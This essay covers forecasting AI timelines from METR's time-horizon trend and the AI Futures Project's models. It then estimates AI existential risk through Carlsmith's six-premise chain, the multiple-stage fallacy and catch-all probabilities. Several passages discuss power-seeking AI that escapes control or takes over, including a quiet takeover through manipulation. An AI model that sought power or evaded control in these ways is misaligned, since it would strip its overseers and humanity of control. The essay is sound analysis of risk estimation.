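Many AI forecasters use a trend from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure behind it, the 50% time horizon. A model's horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR times experts on software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the experts' time. The horizon is the time at which the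 curve passes 50%. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them.

### From a doubling time to a date

METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its horizon at 16 hours or more. Suppose it was exactly 16 hours, and someone wants to know when the horizon will reach 2,000 hours, about a working year. That is 125 times as long, or just under 7 doublings:

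days needed = log₂(2,000 ÷ 16) × doubling time = 6.97 × doubling time.

The doubling time depends on when one starts the trend. METR (2026) gives 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027, puts the recent figure at about four months in *AI Futures Model* (2025). The weights in the table are invented.

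| Doubling time | Days to 2,000 hours | Date | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 620 | November 2027 | 20% |
| Four months | 850 | July 2028 | 30% |
| 131 days | 913 | September 2028 | 30% |
| 196 days | 1,370 | December 2029 | 20% |

The horizon will reach 2,000 hours within two years, by March 2028, only if the doubling time is below 105 days. The weighted average of the four doubling times is 133 days, so a forecaster who assumes the average predicts arrival in 925 days and gives arrival within two years a probability of zero. In the mixture the probability is 20%, the weight on the fastest component. For arrival within three years, assuming the average overstates the probability, at 100% compared with 80% in the mixture.

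The four doubling times are estimates. If each could be off by a factor of 1.2 in either direction (one standard deviation, on a lognormal curve), the chance of arrival within two years rises from 20% to 26%. The fastest component now sometimes gives an arrival after two years, but the two middle ones sometimes give an arrival within two years.

### Where the measurements stop

The starting point is less certain than the table suggests. Since May 2026, METR's page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a notice that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". The longest tasks are about that length. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the original set ranged from one second to 16 hours. When METR added the notice, it had not published horizons for several recent models, including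 GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and it warned readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models.

If the true horizon in March 2026 was 32 hours, one fewer doubling is needed. The four-month component then takes 726 days, just within the two-year limit. With the same allowance for error in each doubling time, the chance of arrival within two years rises from 26% to 45%. A forecaster should therefore account for uncertainty in the starting value as well as the growth rate.

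The meaning of the target is uncertain too. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelance contractor who lacks a regular employee's background. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and it found that AI agents do worse on messier work. A model with a 2,000-hour horizon might therefore still be unable to replace an engineer for a year. In *Timelines Forecast*, the model behind AI 2027, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) had to guess what 80% horizon, the task length at which an AI succeeds four times in five, would make it a "superhuman coder". They defined this as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. Eli Lifland's median was 10 years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Nikola Jurkovic's median was six weeks. If the horizon doubles every four months, getting from the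 bottom of Lifland's range to the top takes about four and a half years.

### Rates and doubling times

Two forecasters can have the same central estimate of a trend and be equally uncertain about it, yet give different dates because one expresses that uncertainty in growth rates and the other in doubling times.

Suppose one forecaster expects three doublings a year, give or take one, and treats every rate from two to four as equally likely. Seven doublings then take 28 months at the middle rate, 21 at the fastest and 42 at the slowest, so the slowest rate delays the date by 14 months while the fastest brings it forward by only 7. A second forecaster expects a doubling every four months, give or take two. Her middle and latest dates match the first forecaster's, but her earliest is 14 months away, so her dates spread evenly around 28 months.

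| Chance of seven doublings within | Even spread over rates | Even spread over doubling times |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 0% | 14% |
| 2 years | 25% | 36% |
| 28 months | 50% | 50% |

The difference arises because time equals doublings divided by the rate, so when the rate is small, a small change in it moves the date a long way. If the first forecaster widened her range to between one and five doublings a year, her slowest date would be seven years away and her fastest 17 months. If she thought growth might stop altogether, she would have to assign some probability to "never". An even spread over doubling times rules out very late dates unless the range is enormous, and it puts more weight on early ones. The forecasters may not have meant to express an opinion about this.

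A lognormal distribution avoids the problem, because if the growth rate is lognormal, the doubling time is too, with the same ratio between its upper and lower percentiles. Lifland and Jurkovic took this approach. Their doubling time in March 2025 had a median of about 4.5 months and an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. Under a lognormal with that range, the seven doublings here would take a median of 33 months, with an 80% range of 17 to 63. The forecast dates have a longer tail on the late side even before the model includes possible delays from a war or a chip shortage.

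### Growth that speeds up

All four components in the first table assume a constant doubling time. Growth is superexponential if each doubling takes less time than the last. In the AI 2027 model, the accelerating component made each one 10% shorter. If the first takes T and each later one takes a fraction d of the one before, then n doublings take

T × (1 − dⁿ) ÷ (1 − d).

With T at four months and d at 0.9, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours in 21 months instead of 28. As n grows, the total time for n doublings approaches T ÷ (1 − d), which is 40 months. The horizon becomes infinite at that point, so it would meet the requirement for a superhuman coder by then whether that requirement is one month or 1,200 years. The date is very sensitive to d: if each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the horizon would become infinite after 80 months, and if each took 15% less, after 27.

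A forecast must also assume when the acceleration starts. In the last column of this table, the doubling time stays constant until the horizon reaches a month of work, then shrinks.

| First doubling takes | Constant | 10% shorter each time, from now | 10% shorter each time, from one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 620 days | 463 days | 581 days |
| Four months | 850 days | 633 days | 795 days |
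| 131 days | 913 days | 681 days | 855 days |
| 196 days | 1,370 days | 1,019 days | 1,279 days |

In 2025, Lifland gave accelerating growth a weight of 45%, constant growth 45% and slowing growth 10%. With these weights, if the acceleration starts at once, three of the four doubling times lead to arrival within two years, and the chance of arrival by then rises from 20% to 45%. If the acceleration starts only at one month, the chance is 18%, slightly below the original 20% because some of the weight is now on slowing growth. Both figures ignore errors in the doubling times. The effect on the earliest dates is larger. Arrival within 18 months is impossible in every constant component, but has a 9% chance if the acceleration starts at once.

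### Should the accelerating component be there?

METR fits a plain exponential. It found that this curve matched the data on AI models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. The case for faster-than-exponential growth is mostly theoretical. The AI Futures Project makes it most fully in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, a reply to a pseudonymous physicist and blogger.

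Lifland's main argument is that the horizon must at some point outgrow any exponential if developers can build an AI that beats people at coding tasks of every length, using a finite amount of computing power and research. Such an AI has an infinite horizon by definition, because it meets the required success rate at every task length. He also argues that long tasks depend on a few general skills, such as planning, breaking up a problem and noticing mistakes. He expects those skills to carry over from one long task to another, so doubling the horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 should be easier than doubling it from one minute to two.

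A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog disputed the end point, arguing that a superhuman AI only needs a horizon longer than what one person could achieve in a lifetime, which exponential growth eventually reaches. Going from 16 hours to a 40-year career takes about 12 doublings, or four years at one doubling every four months. Lifland could answer that an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length won't stop at 40 years. But his argument doesn't establish when growth becomes faster than exponential. He accepts that it could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end, though he doubts it, and his intuition is that substantial acceleration begins when horizons are somewhere between weeks and months. The table shows how much depends on that timing, and accepting that horizons will one day be infinite gives no reason to prefer 45% to 18%.

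In December 2025 Kokotajlo leaned against reading the recent speed-up as a sign of superexponential growth. Other benchmarks had sped up as well, including ones that nobody expects to grow superexponentially, and there was a simpler explanation. Companies began rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning in 2024, and they can't keep doing so at the same pace once it takes up most of their training budget. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* holds instead that superexponential progress is already well under way, at least for 50% horizons. A forecaster who agrees would count the speed-up twice if she used it to give more weight to both the 89-day doubling time and acceleration.

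More data would normally help, but Kokotajlo worried that METR would have more or less given up measuring horizons by 2027, because long tasks are so expensive to build and to time people on. Nobody could then tell whether horizons were growing at a steady pace or on course to become infinite. The notice about 16 hours suggests that this problem arose early.

### How the AI Futures models mix them

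The 2025 model repeatedly drew its parameters at random and selected one of the three kinds of growth with fixed probabilities. Jurkovic's weights were 50% exponential, 40% superexponential and 10% subexponential. These labels describe the trend before AI starts to speed up AI research. The model added that speedup to all three kinds of growth, so even its "exponential" runs accelerated in calendar time. Lifland and Jurkovic also built a second model, based on a benchmark of AI research tasks and the gaps between it and real work, then adjusted the results by judgement.

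| Forecast for a superhuman coder | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon model, Lifland, April 2025 | 2027 | 2025 to 2039 |
| Horizon model, Jurkovic, April 2025 | 2027 | 2025 to 2033 |
| Horizon model, Lifland, May 2025 | 2029 | 2026 to 2052 |
| Overall view, Lifland, April 2025 | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Overall view, Jurkovic, April 2025 | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Three forecasters from the firm FutureSearch | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

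titotal objected that superexponential growth had far too much weight for the evidence offered, that the model fitted the past badly when run backwards, and that many different curves fit the same data. The complaint about the starting horizon is the most interesting mathematically. The formula T ÷ (1 − d) doesn't contain the starting horizon, so if one changes it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and leaves everything else alone, the model still reaches infinity on the same day.

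In their reply, the AI Futures Project agreed about the many curves and admitted that their original reasoning on acceleration was underdeveloped. They now thought 45% was too low. On the starting horizon, they answered that the doubling time depends on the level of ability, not the calendar date, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, which shifts the whole curve later. In the running example, if doubling from 16 hours takes 4 months, then doubling from 8 hours should take 4.4 months, and the horizon reaches infinity after 44 months instead of 40. That seems a good answer for anyone who already believes in the curve, but it doesn't give a reason to believe in it.

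The poor fit to the past came largely from a programming error in how the model calculated AI's contribution to research. Fixing it moved the median about nine months later. All the corrections together, including those from another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median in the horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The group said a revision of this size was normal for such a young subject. A few coding mistakes affected the probability of early dates about as much as disagreement over growth did.

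The group replaced the model in December 2025. With every parameter at its median, the old horizon model had put a superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth was superexponential and September 2028 if it was exponential. The new model gives December 2031, mostly because it assumes AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated. Its median d of 0.92 still implies accelerating growth. When Kokotajlo removed the acceleration, his median for an "automated coder", which can replace a company's whole coding staff, moved from late 2029 to 2034. When he also shortened the doubling time to four months, it came back to 2030. Faster doubling can thus almost offset the effect of removing acceleration on the median date.

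Lifland's overall distribution for the same milestone had its 10th percentile in mid-2027, its median in mid-2032 and its 90th percentile in 2085. He had added about a year and a half to the model's median, mainly to account for flaws he couldn't identify and possible data shortages. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved to mid-2028 and that Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. A later update from the project moved the dates slightly earlier again.

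METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that horizons don't grow superexponentially and that AI never does 100% of the research, and describes both assumptions as deliberately conservative. Its date is still within a few years of the AI Futures Project's. A model can forecast an early median date without assuming acceleration, although it may need that assumption to give a high probability to the next year or two.

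### Broad timelines

If a forecast date depends so much on choices nobody can check, perhaps forecasters should stop trying to pick one. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026) argues for this. People usually debate whether "timelines", the time left until AI transforms the world, are short or long. Ord thinks most people should instead spread their belief over a wide range of dates.

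Ord gives two reasons for holding a wide range of dates. First, well-informed people disagree by decades, and a narrow range leaves very little chance that some of them see the matter more clearly than the forecaster does. Second, many of those people hold wide distributions themselves. His main example is Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of its happening by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord imagines a policymaker who listens to all this and concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks that is a better summary than "four years", which most people would take to mean three to five.

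The argument from disagreement is weaker if the experts all rely on the same few trends, as several of them do with METR's. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence, but any one person would also have less reason to be confident, so the case for a wide range mostly holds.

Ord's own distribution is for the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the pace of science and technology. It has a median of 2038 and an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. He draws practical conclusions from the chance of late arrival. By 2035 the leading companies, the governments and even the core technology of AI may be different, so plans that depend on today's details lose value. Slow projects, such as founding a research field or writing a book, deserve more attention than they get. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI a 1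 in 5 chance of arriving sooner, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. He also wants governments to prepare for early arrival more than the probabilities alone would justify, because the world would be least ready then.

One reader accepted nearly all of this but still thought that most people should focus on short timelines. The reader argued that early arrival is more dangerous, that fewer people are working on it now than will be later, and that it is easier to plan for a world that resembles today's. The reader also expected work aimed at early arrival to keep more of its value if AI came late than late-case work would if AI came early. These are claims about how much good the work does, so a wide distribution over dates can't refute them. But the probability of early arrival affects how much more good early-case work must do to justify the focus. With Ord's 20% chance of arrival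 within five years, work that helps only if AI comes early has to do more than four times as much good in that case as late-case work does if AI comes late. If early-case work does half as much good as late-case work when AI is late, it only has to do more than twice as much when AI is early. The reader put the chance of fully automated AI research within five years at 50%, and at that probability almost any advantage is enough.

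### One forecaster's spread and the spread between forecasters

The milestones in this table differ, so the dates are only roughly comparable. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, is Ord's example of someone with long timelines.

| Forecaster | Milestone | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2027 | 2030 | after 2050 |
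| Lifland, December 2025 | AI can replace a company's coders | mid-2027 | mid-2032 | 2085 |
| Ord | Transformative AI | 2029 | 2038 | about 2126 |
| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | | 2045 | |

The medians span 15 years, while each of the three ranges spans more than 20 and Ord's spans nearly a century. The variance of an equal mixture of several people's distributions is the average of their variances plus the variance of their means. If each distribution is lognormal in years from 2026 and Erdil is about as unsure as the others, over four-fifths of the mixture's variance on the logarithmic scale comes from within the individual distributions. Ord says one could do a lot worse than such a mixture of Kokotajlo's, Erdil's and Cotra's distributions. Their 2023 forecasts overlapped heavily despite having very different medians.

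The probability of an early arrival varies a good deal between forecasters. Kokotajlo gave 27% to arrival by 2028, while Ord gives 10% to arrival within three years. A book that takes five years to write has an 80% chance of being in time on Ord's distribution, but less than an even chance on Kokotajlo's.

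## Outcomes that need several steps to happen

Powerful AI could arrive early without causing a catastrophe, because several other things would also have to happen. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each step and multiply them, but the result depends heavily on whether the same unknown affects several steps.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, estimates the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. It considers APS ("advanced, planning, strategically aware") systems, meaning systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion, that make plans, and that understand what they would gain by controlling people. Each probability in the table assumes that everything in the rows above it has happened.

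| By 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
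| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that can happen even if one of the premises is false. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

He didn't claim much precision. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. In the discussion under *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, he reported that low estimates for the premises gave about 0.1% and high ones about 40%. Drawing the premises at random from ranges gave a narrower spread, but he noted that this misses some correlations between them. If the draws are independent, a low value for one premise is usually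 offset by a high value for another. Multiplying all the low values assumes that if one premise is less likely than he thought, they all are.

### One unknown or six

In an invented example, an outcome requires a chain of six steps. Each step has a probability of either 0.9 or 0.3, and the forecaster gives the two values equal weight. She can calculate the probability of the outcome in three ways.

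| Assumption | All six steps happen | At least one happens |
|---|---|---|
| Every step has the mean probability, 0.6 | 4.7% | 99.6% |
| Each step is 0.9 or 0.3, independently of the others | 4.7% | 99.6% |
| One shared unknown makes all six 0.9 or all six 0.3 | 26.6% | 94.1% |

Assuming the mean gives 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. With six independent unknowns the answer is the same, because the means of independent factors multiply, as they did in the toy galaxy. With one shared unknown it is

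½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.3⁶ = ½ × 53.1% + ½ × 0.07% = 26.6%.

The forecaster is equally unsure about each step in the last two rows. If all six steps depend on the same unknown, they all have the high probability half the time, compared with 1 time in 64 if each step has its own independent unknown.

A shared unknown raises the probability of a catastrophe that needs six things to go wrong, but lowers it if any one of them is enough, as when any of six companies could cause the catastrophe alone. The mixture raises the chance that none of the six events happens from 0.4⁶, or 0.4%, to ½ × 0.1⁶ + ½ × 0.7⁶, or 5.9%. It likewise made an accident at the plant within a century less likely.

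What matters is therefore whether the steps share their unknowns, much more than how uncertain each step is. For two steps with uncertain probabilities x and y, the exact relation is

mean of xy = (mean of x) × (mean of y) + covariance of x and y.

The covariance is positive if x and y tend to be high together, and zero if they are independent. It can also be negative. For example, gradual AI progress might make expensive but containable accidents more likely and a final loss of control less likely. If each step's probability is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3, and one is 0.9 exactly when the other is 0.3, both steps happen with a probability of 27%, compared with 36% if the two probabilities are independent.

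Even partial sharing matters. If the forecaster gives 25% probability to the version with one shared unknown and 75% to the version with six independent ones, her forecast is 10%, about twice the single-value forecast.

She can also get 26.6% without writing down a mixture if she estimates each step's probability assuming the earlier steps have happened. If the first step happens, the weight on the high value rises from 50% to 75%, so the second step has a probability of 75% instead of 60%. The next four have probabilities of 84%, 88%, 89% and 90%, and the six numbers multiply to 26.6%. If Carlsmith fully adjusted the probability of each premise for the truth of the earlier ones, his 5% already accounts for the unknowns they share. He worried that people find this adjustment hard and so treat premises as less correlated than they are.

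### Building in a shared unknown

The most direct method is to name the common cause and compute the chain once for each of its possible states. Suppose that controlling advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy. Suppose also that Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth premises have probabilities of 70%, 90% and 70% in the hard case, and 10%, 40% and 10% in the easy case. These invented figures average to his 40%, 65% and 40%. With his other three premises unchanged, the average chance of catastrophe across the two cases is 11%, almost all of it from the hard case. This would correct his 5% only if he had not updated on the earlier premises at all. If he updated in part, the right answer is between 5% and 11%.

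Forecasters who can't name a cause of the dependence between steps can still model it with a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one without changing any of them. Perrier cites Sklar's theorem, which guarantees that a modeller can split any joint distribution into its separate distributions and a copula. The modeller can then choose the probability of each step separately from how strongly the steps depend on one another.

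For steps that either happen or don't, one version of the method draws a score for each step from a normal distribution. A step with a 60% probability happens if its score falls in the top 60% of the distribution. If the scores are independent, all six steps happen 4.7% of the time, as before. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.2, the probability rises to 11%, and at 0.5 it is 22%. At a correlation of 1 it is 60%, because the steps then either all happen or all fail.

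Perrier's examples come from industrial workflows, where records of past failures can help set the correlation. Nobody has such records for Carlsmith's premises. A named cause seems better for a forecast like his, since people can more easily debate how hard alignment is than whether a correlation should be 0.2 or 0.5.

Perrier also describes Markov chains, in which the chance of moving to the next state depends only on the present state. These work well for a machine that goes from normal operation to a minor fault and then to a breakdown. They can give wrong probabilities if the state leaves out a hidden cause. In the six-step example, a chain whose state records only whether the last step happened would give each step after the first a 75% chance if the previous one happened. The chance of all six happening would then be 14%, about half the correct answer, because the chain ignores any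 successes before the last one.

The third method is to ask for the conditional probabilities more carefully. For example, before giving a number for Carlsmith's fifth premise, an expert could describe a world in which the first four have come true: companies have deployed power-seeking systems, the damage has passed $1 trillion, and earlier warnings were not enough to prevent it. The expert could then list the most likely reasons this happened before estimating the chance that people regain control. Those reasons, such as careless companies or weak governments, probably also make recovery less likely.

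### The Analytica model

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes rebuilding Carlsmith's calculation in Analytica, the software Lumina used for its Fermi model. Open Philanthropy had asked experts to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities. The reviewers' median estimate of the risk was 9.15%, but their estimates varied enormously.

The rebuild replaces each of the six probabilities with a distribution, following an essay on parameter uncertainty by the modeller Bates. The width of each distribution comes from the spread of the reviewers' answers, measured in log-odds. The model then draws the six values independently and multiplies them.

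When the distributions were centred on Carlsmith's own figures, widening them lowered the median result from 5% to about 0.75%. The mean result fell very slightly, because the modellers held each premise's median fixed, which let its mean shift a little as the distribution widened.

The chance of a catastrophe is the mean, which wider distributions leave unchanged if the premises are independent. Wider distributions do lower the median, which makes the world look safer, but the article calls this an illusion. If the model instead requires six things to go right for survival, the same extra uncertainty lowers the median chance of survival and makes the world look more dangerous. The uncertainty had a real effect in the Fermi calculation because the question there was how often the number of civilizations falls below one.

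That argument relies on the premises being independent. The article accepts that their covariances are probably not zero, but the model leaves them out. Suppose the doubt about each premise has a standard deviation of one unit of log-odds, which would put a premise with a median of 40% between 20% and 64% about two-thirds of the time. Carlsmith's figures then give a mean of 4.8% if the doubts are independent and 12% if they are completely shared. When they are completely shared, the median stays at 5.1%, because all six premises reach their medians together. The fall in the median therefore depends on the assumption of independence as well as on uncertainty.

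Independent draws also create sets of opinions that perhaps nobody holds, such as one pairing one reviewer's pessimism about alignment with another's confidence that people would contain any accident. If reviewers who are pessimistic about one premise tend to be pessimistic about the others, drawing all of one reviewer's estimates together would preserve that pattern and be an easy improvement to the model.

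### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75%. *Multiple stage fallacy* uses the case to explain an error described by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk: one can make almost anything look unlikely by listing enough stages and giving each a moderate probability.

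As the article says, Silver's 2% wasn't necessarily wrong. Suppose he had given a 5% probability to Trump being a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of passing each of the six stages, and a 95% probability to his being a weak one, with a 10% chance at each. Trump's chance of the nomination would have been 2.7% at the start and 81% after he passed four stages. His chance of passing the first stage would have been 14%, and his chance of passing each of the last two, once he reached it, about 90%. Assuming a 50% chance at every stage gives nearly the same initial probability of nomination but becomes badly wrong as soon as results start to come in.

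Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's diagnosis in full. Yudkowsky's main complaint is that people update too little when they imagine that the earlier stages succeeded, much less than they would if they saw it happen. In the six-step example, someone who keeps every step at 60% makes this mistake and gets 4.7% instead of 26.6%.

Yudkowsky also complains that people overlook other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith agreed that his premises leave out some routes and called his estimate a lower bound. For instance, developers might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He doubted that such cases made up more than half of the risk, but if they made up half, the total would be about 10%. Another gap came up at a workshop on the Analytica model, where some participants imagined a quiet takeover through manipulation and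 economic pressure. In that scenario, $1 trillion of damage seemed an unnatural step.

Finally, people avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who never goes above 80% can give a chain of six near-certain steps at most 26%, and splitting it into twelve lowers that limit to 7%. Carlsmith tested his own figures for this effect by merging his six premises into three. He gave the three 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak check because he was already used to thinking about the six.

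Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should use the method. Kaufman, whose estimate of the chance that cryonics works was one of Yudkowsky's bad examples, disagreed. He had already made each of his probabilities conditional on the earlier steps. He argued that listing the steps helps people avoid overoptimistic plans, and that businesses use the same method successfully to estimate how many visitors to a website will buy something. That case is much easier, though, because a business can measure the share of visitors who complete each step.

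Carlsmith argued in defence that a direct guess at the final answer can hide how many things have to go right or wrong. A commenter on his draft added that good forecasters often break questions up. In geopolitics, people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, and asking how a quarrel would lead to a war usually lowers the estimate. The longest chain this commenter remembered using had four steps.

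Forecasts can also be biased upward. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* looks at forecasts that combine many separate routes to an outcome. If someone is unwilling to go below 10% for any of ten far-fetched routes, gives each one 10%, and treats them as independent, she will conclude that there is a 65% chance that at least one will happen.

Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, thought 5% was "much too low". He thought survival requires several things to go right, and he objected to treating catastrophe as the outcome that needs many things to happen. Lifland raised a similar concern in *Eli's review of “Is power seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Carlsmith's report asks whether the world avoids a catastrophe. Lifland thought readers would give higher risk estimates if they were asked whether the world reaches a state in which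 catastrophe has become very unlikely.

A forecaster with consistent beliefs gets the same answer whether they list the conditions for catastrophe or the conditions for survival. In practice, the two lists lead to different answers because they prompt people to think of different things. The first leaves out other ways to fail, and the second leaves out ways people might survive without meeting every condition. It is worth writing both lists and finding out why they disagree.

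The method seems to explain only part of the disagreement among the reviewers. Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, worked through Carlsmith's six premises before looking at his figures and got 3%, which he later raised to about 4%. Soares also used a chain, but with three steps, to which he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, for a product of 77%. Merging Carlsmith's premises into three left Carlsmith's estimate at 5%, so the number of steps can't account for the gap. Soares thinks that alignment is much harder than Carlsmith does, and that people will respond to warnings much less well. Those beliefs are a shared unknown because they raise the probabilities of several premises at once, so a forecaster who can't decide between Carlsmith and Soares should mix their final answers instead of averaging them premise by premise.

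### When the order of events is uncertain

Carlsmith's chain considers only whether the steps happen by 2070, not when, and assumes that nothing else can happen first and prevent them. Bates, a health economics modeller, examined this assumption in a second essay. The new model has three possible outcomes: AI escapes human control, the alignment problem is completely solved, or there is a catastrophe with another cause, such as a pandemic or a lasting totalitarian government. Whichever happens first rules out the other two.

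The inputs came from Bates's 2022 survey of people concerned about AI risk. The median respondent expected a catastrophe, if one happened, between 2054 and 2057, and a solution to alignment in 2060. If a forecaster uses only those dates, the solution always arrives a few years too late. Bates instead drew the dates at random from the survey answers, thousands of times, and kept the probability of each step at its mean so that only the timing would change. This lowered the chance of a catastrophe from AI outside human control by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%.

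For example, suppose the catastrophe is expected in 2055 and the solution in 2060, and each date is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 years. If the dates are independent, the solution still has a 41% chance of coming first. In Bates's model, moving the invention of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, because it left more time to solve alignment.

Part of the fall from 9.8% to 6.7% is not reassuring, because in some runs a different catastrophe came first. The model also treats alignment as a single discovery that reduces the risk to zero, and Bates accepted that it probably won't happen like that. The model may also count the chance of solving alignment twice, since respondents who gave a low probability of catastrophe may have already assumed that someone would solve it in time.

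Fast AI progress would probably bring forward both the date alignment is solved and the date of catastrophe, especially if AI helps with alignment research. If the two dates in the example have a correlation of 0.8, the solution comes first 30% of the time instead of 41%. In the survey, only about a fifth of the answers put the solution before the catastrophe. If Bates drew the two dates separately, some runs paired one person's early date for alignment with another's late date for catastrophe, and the reduction implied by the survey could be smaller than a third.

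## Allowing for a wrong model and for weights without evidence

A mixture covers only the possibilities that the forecaster has listed. The engineers by the river assigned weights summing to 100% to four accounts of it, which left no probability for a fifth that nobody had thought of. Such an omission hardly affects a forecast of 30%, but when the listed models put an outcome at one in a billion, most of the real risk may come from possibilities that they leave out.

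### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument,

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the argument looks solid and has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw. Suppose also that the catastrophe would still be unlikely if there were a flaw, again at 1 in 1,000. Then

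P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the report had called the catastrophe impossible, the answer would have been practically the same.

This is a mixture of two components, one of which is a catch-all for the possibility that the argument is flawed. Cotra's 10% for "none of these" was also a catch-all, but it covered only the case in which all six of her estimates were too low.

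A catch-all matters most for extreme probabilities. If the report had said 10%, the same two numbers would have changed the answer to 9.99%.

Retraction rates give some evidence of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite Cokol and colleagues, who found that journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers. Cokol and colleagues estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Even the higher rate is a lower bound on serious errors, since many never lead to a retraction.

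Ord and colleagues suggest separately estimating the chances that an argument's background theory is adequate, that the model built on it is adequate, and that the calculations are correct. Theories, models and calculations have all failed in famous cases. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. If a forecaster gives the three chances as 99.9%, 99% and 99.5%, the argument has a 98.4% chance of being sound, which leaves a 1.6% weight for the catch-all.

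The probability of the outcome if the argument fails is harder to estimate. One way is to ask what probability the forecaster would have given if she had never seen the argument. Suppose her model gives a tenfold acceleration of AI progress a probability of 0.01%, she would have said 2% without the model, and she thinks the model has a 5% chance of being badly wrong. Her forecast is then 0.11%, eleven times the model's estimate.

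### The collider case

Ord and colleagues applied their formula to the risk from particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, some people worried it might create "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the Earth into more of the same matter. Physicists answered that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe without having destroyed the stars. One team used this argument to put the risk below 2 in a billion for each year of operation.

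The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one. The possibility of an error would then add more than 2 in a billion to the probability of disaster, unless the chance of disaster given an error was below about 1 in 1.5 million.

The collider's safety analyses contained errors. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a second team derived a bound of 1 in 5,000 under one set of assumptions and described it as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent pointed out problems in the analysis, the team changed the bound to 1 in 50,000 and withdrew the remark. When the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the cosmic-ray argument. People can only observe a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety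 than it seems.

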